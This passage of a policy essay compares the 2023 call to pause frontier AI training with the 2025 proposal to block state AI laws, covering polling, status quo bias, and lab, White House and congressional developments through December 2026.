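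But TechNet never asked about a moratorium. The House bill would have removed state rules without creating a national policy, so a voter who wanted national rules had no particular reason to support it. In the same poll, 70 percent agreed that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". A bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws might have surprised many of those voters. After the Senate vote, Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025) cited TechNet's result alongside an April study by the Pew Research Center in which the public worried that government would not go far enough in regulating AI. The two findings are compatible if people want rules and would rather have them from Congress.

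The results also fit with the polls on the pause, since a person who wants more control over AI can support a halt in training, oppose a ban on state laws and prefer a national standard. No pollster asked the same people all three questions, so nobody knows how many held this combination of views. But the totals show that the public doesn't support every proposal to stop and wait. In YouGov's second poll, supporters of pausing AI development outnumbered opponents by about three to one, while the Institute for Family Studies found that opponents of stopping state regulation outnumbered supporters by about the same ratio.

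Opinion on state laws changed little over the following months. In a November 2025 survey, 57 percent of Americans opposed blocking state AI rules through the annual defense bill, and 19 percent supported it (RCN America Virginia, 2025). Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (April 2026) includes a poll in which 43 percent of Trump voters opposed preemption and 25 percent supported it, while 70 percent of Harris voters opposed it. About a third of Trump voters took neither side, so a Republican senator who wanted preemption was not defying a majority of the party's own voters.

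### Does calling something the status quo change the answer?

Both camps have tried to present their position as the status quo, and there is good evidence that doing so can help. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave nearly 500 students a questionnaire about a series of decisions. In one, the students imagined inheriting a large sum from a great-uncle and chose among four investments: shares in a moderately risky company, shares in a riskier one, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some read that they had inherited cash, so none of the four was the existing choice. Others read that much of the money was already in one of the four and that moving it would cost almost nothing.

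Students were more likely to choose an investment if they already held it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the same pattern in other decisions, and it was stronger when there were more options. They extrapolated to an election between two candidates who would otherwise tie, and estimated that the incumbent would win by 59 percent to 41.

*Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* (Hartman, Doane and Woo, 1991) reports a larger effect in a survey of California electricity customers, who had a real status quo. One group with reliable power and another with frequent outages ranked several combinations of reliability and price. About 60 percent of the first group preferred the service they had, and only 6 percent wanted the other group's service at a 30 percent discount. In the second group, 58 percent preferred their own less reliable service, and 6 percent would have paid 30 percent more for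 the better one. The groups may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to believe that each just happened to have the service that suited it.

If the AI polls contain a similar bias, it probably reduced support for the six-month pause. Respondents would understand that development continues without a pause, so the pause is the departure from the status quo. More of them still supported it than opposed it. The bias may have increased opposition to the state-law moratorium, because respondents heard that Congress would "block" something states could already do. A shift of nine points, the size of the incumbent's gain in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's example, would not reverse any result in the table. For instance, the Institute for Family Studies figures would change from 55–18 to 46–27. This is only a rough guide, because the effect varies greatly between decisions.

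None of these polls changed which option respondents heard described as the current state of affairs. YouGov's random test varied the arguments about the pause, but development was the implied default in all three versions. An experiment could vary the default directly by giving random groups the same two choices with different introductions:

| | Training | State law |
|---|---|---|
| **Choices** | Companies train more powerful models during the next six months, or they do not | States enforce AI-specific laws during the next five years, or they do not |
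| **No default** | The choices alone | The choices alone |
| **First default** | "Companies now release more powerful models every year." | "States can now pass and enforce their own AI laws." |
| **Second default** | "People now use AI models of a certain power." | "Most AI products now operate under general laws." |

All four introductions are true, or nearly so, so each camp can use the one it prefers. The questions should avoid "pause", "ban" and "moratorium", or vary those words separately, so that pollsters don't mistake a reaction to the word for a reaction to the default. To reliably detect a change from 50 to 59 percent, a pollster would need roughly 480 people in each group, or about 1,450 in all if everyone answered both questions. Detecting a five-point change would take about three times as many.

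If people's answers changed with the poll's introduction, majority support for either moratorium would partly reflect which side had described the present more persuasively. If their answers stayed the same, their views would depend on what they think of AI and the laws, and neither side would gain much by claiming to keep the status quo.

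## What happened after both moratoria failed

Labs kept training larger models after March 2023, and states kept passing AI laws after July 2025. It is therefore possible to check what each camp predicted would happen without its moratorium. The benefits and drawbacks of a pause or a ban can't be observed, because neither took effect.

### Frontier training after the pause letter

No leading lab paused. Elon Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023, less than four months after the letter. Two years later xAI released Grok 4, trained with about 25 times the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-4. Musk's decision fits the Institute's picture of a race that nobody can risk leaving, but it also shows that signing the letter committed people to very little.

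The models improved enormously. In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mentions the proof alongside a spate of hacks known or suspected to have involved AI. Ng and LeCun had argued in April 2023 that a pause was pointless partly because human-level AI was decades away, an estimate that now looks far too long.

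AI also took over much of the work of building AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company reported that Claude writes over 90 percent of its code. Anthropic also warned investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The Institute collected these facts to attack Anthropic, but the company had little reason to invent a risk in a document for investors.

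Thierer and his co-authors warned in 2023 that a pause would delay benefits and help China. The Riemann proof is the kind of benefit they had in mind, though a six-month pause would probably have delayed it by months at most. Nobody can check the warning about China because the American labs never stopped.

### What became of the letter's requests

The Institute had wanted the pause to give governments and outside experts time to build a system of oversight. Parts of that system emerged without a pause, but slowly and mostly as voluntary measures.

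| Request in the pause letter | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Shared safety protocols** | Three states have passed laws on frontier developers' own safety frameworks; six companies have set January dates for control standards |
| **Independent audits** | The same six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December |
| **New regulatory authorities** | The European Union has had an AI Office since 2024; no US agency has a statutory power to license frontier models |
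| **Tracking of computing power** | President Biden ordered companies to report the largest training runs in 2023; President Trump revoked the order in 2025 |
| **Watermarks** | California has a law on them; Congress has passed none |
| **Liability for harm** | A draft bill in Congress would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI business signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House in September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as continued self-regulation. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls the accord nonbinding. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the deadline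 for auditors came in December.

Government testing is voluntary too. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that a June order lets security agencies examine new models early but gives them no authority to block a launch. The White House finished the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

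If the companies meet their deadline, outside auditors will arrive 45 months after the Institute asked for them. This supports the Institute's admission that governance would take longer than six months. A pause might have made everyone work faster, but it might also have ended before anyone finished writing the protocols.

Anthropic had adopted something close to the letter's central rule, promising to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models, but it dropped that promise in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic presented the change as a pragmatic response to changed political and competitive conditions, and that it now commits to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts. The episode supports the Institute's claim that competition wears down restraint, but it also weakens the case for the Institute's first remedy, which was to ask the labs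 to restrain themselves.

### The pause returns, this time from the labs

In June 2026, Anthropic executives Marina Favaro and Jack Clark proposed a globally coordinated agreement to temporarily stop or slow the development of frontier models, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement.

Some researchers suspected a business motive. Scientific American reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock market listing days earlier, and quotes Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, who accused the big companies of joining a "hype train". The timing looks bad for Anthropic, but other labs' employees soon made similar arguments. In July, staff from several rival companies signed a statement asking Washington to support international work on the tools a slowdown would need, though according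 to Fortune (2026) they did not yet ask any company to slow down. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he favored both voluntary steps to slow the pace and binding rules for every company (Fortune, 2026).

In 2023 the Institute could only guess that the labs "themselves would like a pause". By late 2026 several of their leaders had publicly asked for some form of slowdown.

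The Institute no longer wanted to leave the matter to AI companies. On 28 September, its policy director, Mark Brakel, gave its response to a joint call by heads of state for control of frontier AI. In *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), he urged countries to make companies limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) at once, "until the research to make it safe has been done". He also asked governments to invest in hardware that could verify a deal between the United States and China, and not to shield AI companies from liability. Four days earlier, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) had made a similar appeal on behalf of civil society groups.

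Brakel's request would limit one way of building models, whereas the 2023 pause letter's limit covered any model above a certain power. Under Brakel's limit, a lab could presumably train a model far beyond GPT-4 if humans stayed in charge of the research. The limit has a condition for ending and no minimum length, which avoids one of the letter's ambiguities, but Brakel did not say who would decide that the research was finished.

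### Two labs slow down

On 30 November Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who in 2023 had rejected a pause for a set period, called for a "speed limit" on AI. Landymore reports that Anthropic was delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In future it would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

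These delays are short compared with the six months the pause letter asked for. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a six-week halt makes the largest run smaller than it would otherwise be by a factor of 5^(6/52), or about 1.2. A six-month halt makes it smaller by a factor of about 2.2.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI disclosed that their company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September. They wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). So a leading lab can pause alone, at least briefly. But the Institute had wanted a public, verifiable pause, and OpenAI announced this one two months later and named no outside verifier.

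An agreement among all the labs would spread that burden, but competitors who jointly promised not to train beyond a certain level might break competition law. A limit imposed by Congress would avoid that problem, which is an argument for the letter's fallback, a government moratorium, over its first request, a voluntary pause.

### Perplexity as a measure of power

In 2023 the Institute had no good way to define "more powerful than GPT-4". OpenAI's November proposals include a possible measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text after pretraining and before any further training. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and a perplexity of 3 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely fragments. Labs usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

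OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief gives a loss of about 0.99 on this test for GPT-3.5, and says that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, those figures correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits on this measure and not cross the first limit until they can monitor AI behavior to an agreed standard.

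OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, calls for both smarter AI and limits on superintelligence "relative to people". Labs would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI now accepts, as the Institute wanted, that developers must show safety first, though only for models more advanced than today's.

Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too dismissive if the monitoring standard is demanding, but it would be accurate if labs raised each limit as they approached it.

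Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. Each lab tests on its own code, so their scores are not comparable. Loss also does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward successful outputs. In his best example, reported in the Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Kaplan warned that if a cap covered only pretraining, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

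Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as capability at the frontier, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. If that holds for the leading labs, which he considers far from certain, a cap would remove about half of the progress, or as little as a quarter. The slowdown could be even smaller, because his data come from a period when labs had no cap to work around.

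The 2023 proposal had the same weakness. It used training compute as its proxy, so a lab barred from using more compute than GPT-4 did could have improved its models in other ways. As a remedy, Kaplan suggests having outside evaluators work inside the labs, which is close to the oversight the Institute requested in 2023.

### State frontier laws and their costs

California's SB 53 was the first of three state laws on frontier models, and New York and Illinois followed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This judgment is notable because the institute had published Rinehart's defense of the moratorium the year before, although its scholars' views are their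 own.

The costs are much less clear. The projection that supporters of the moratorium cited covered only privacy laws. Nobody appears to have published a measured cost for the frontier laws, and California's law took effect only in January 2026. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the entrepreneur in a dorm room whom Thierer described would have no duties under it. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

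The leading labs also released much stronger models during the law's first year, so it probably didn't slow them much. But this doesn't show how other state laws, such as those on hiring tools or chatbots, affected small firms, which were the main concern of the ban's supporters.

### Preemption without a new statute

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, within five months of the Senate vote. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, sought to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the annual defense bill. President Trump demanded one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). A civil rights advocate replied that the ban had nothing to do with defense. Jones notes that this attempt also failed. Both times, the sponsors attached the ban to a bill that Congress was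 almost certain to pass, which suggests they doubted it could pass alone.

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the order required the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and that states with "onerous" laws would lose access to some of their BEAD broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order relied on courts, agencies and grant conditions, and did not claim to eliminate those laws directly.

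Only the Justice Department had met its deadline when Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a group that studies technology law, reviewed the agencies' progress for the Washington Legal Foundation in June 2026. The Commerce Department had not published its list of onerous laws, so the Federal Communications Commission could not start the work that depended on it. The Federal Trade Commission was more than two months late with a policy statement. On 1 July, it voted to seek comments on a draft under which federal law would override statutes like Colorado's where the two conflict.

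The order's main success came in Colorado, where Musk's xAI sued in April to stop the state's AI law. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and the state agreed not to enforce the law for the time being. WLF says the court "fully blocked enforcement", while Broadband Breakfast says Colorado rewrote the law before any court had ruled. Both may be right if the judge only put the state's agreement into effect without ruling on the constitutional question.

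In May, Governor Polis signed a narrower replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". So the state law that supporters of the moratorium criticized most never took effect in its original form, and Congress did not have to act. But a lawsuit deals with only one statute at a time, and most states kept their AI laws.

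### From three years of preemption to a federal floor

In March 2026 the White House returned to Congress with recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", wording very close to the test that had helped defeat the Blackburn-Cruz compromise.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more developed plan on 4 June, the draft Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, but not their use. Large developers would have had to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in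 property damage. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that leading labs would have faced federal audits twice a year.

This draft addressed the main complaints about the 2025 moratorium. It was shorter, spared most laws on deepfakes and hiring, and replaced state rules with federal ones. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards.

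Many opponents rejected it anyway. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation had said in 2025 that targeted preemption was open to debate if a federal framework came with it. He now called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Carson can say that this framework was too weak, but supporters of preemption have some reason to doubt that he would accept any framework they could offer. A commission of House Democrats also dismissed the draft, within hours of its release according to Tech Times.

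Congress then made little progress on AI legislation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. According to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026), the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterm elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

The debate changed after the Democrats won both chambers in November. Obernolte and Trahan had followed their draft with the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a revision with "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal one does. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which law is more protective. The answer isn't obvious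 if, for example, a state requires fewer audits but faster incident reports.

By early December Congress had two other serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three preempts stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
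- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities".

The SAFE draft would let a federal agency order a slowdown, as the Institute had asked governments to do in 2023 if the labs would not slow down on their own. The power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost at once, but most other provisions would start only after 18 months. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would use about 11 times as much compute by then. None of the bills is law, and any of them would need President Trump's signature.

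### Whether the fears came true

The feared patchwork has only partly appeared. Companies face a growing number of AI laws that differ from state to state, but the three frontier laws cover much the same ground, as the six attorneys general predicted when they wrote that states copy one another. In June 2026, Jung, who favors federal preemption, still said a patchwork "seems inevitable" rather than describing an existing burden he could measure. Supporters of the ban can fairly reply that pressure from Washington helped make Colorado retreat, and that the state might otherwise have become the outlier they feared.

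Another of their predictions was less accurate. Thierer had argued that the moratorium would give a divided Congress time, and Rinehart thought that active states gave its members an excuse to avoid hard decisions. The states stayed active, and Congress produced more detailed proposals than before, several of them modeled on state laws, but passed none. If the House text had become law, AI companies would by now have spent 17 months free of most AI-specific state laws with no federal statute in their place, as Capriglione and the governors had warned. Nothing since the vote suggests that Congress would have acted faster under a moratorium, though it might have.

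The loss of control of civilization that the pause letter warned about has not happened, but the evidence that it could happen is stronger than it was in 2023. At that time, the Institute relied mainly on a survey of researchers, and the labs had issued most of their warnings without giving anything up. By late 2026, two leading labs had delayed their own work over safety, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. These are still judgments about the future. Because the Institute never gave a date for the danger, three years without a loss of control don't refute its prediction, but the lack of a date also makes the prediction hard to test in time for the result to matter.

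In 2023, the labs' critics recommended fixing problems as they appeared. That approach worked tolerably for deepfakes, which dozens of states now restrict. It is less convincing for recursive self-improvement, because the labs themselves doubt they would have time to correct a mistake.

### A starting point that moved

In March 2023 the Institute could call for stopping at GPT-4 because nothing more powerful was on the market. No major proposal in 2026 would return to that level. Brakel wanted to limit how labs build the next models, OpenAI wanted thresholds that rise over time, and the SAFE draft would regulate the rate of growth. All three accept the current models, which are far beyond the limit that more than 27,000 people signed the letter to support. Withdrawing these models now would disrupt the companies, hospitals and laboratories that depend on them, whereas GPT-4 was eight days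 old when the letter appeared and hardly anyone depended on it yet.

State law became established in a similar way. In May 2025 Thierer and his allies could still present AI-specific state laws as a departure from the norm, since most were new and Colorado's had not taken effect. By December 2026 the largest developers were reporting to California under a law that had been in force for almost a year, and the leading bills in Congress treated such laws as a minimum. Carson referred to "the current floor on state AI legislation" when he attacked the June draft. Members of Congress who want to remove that floor now have to explain what will replace it.
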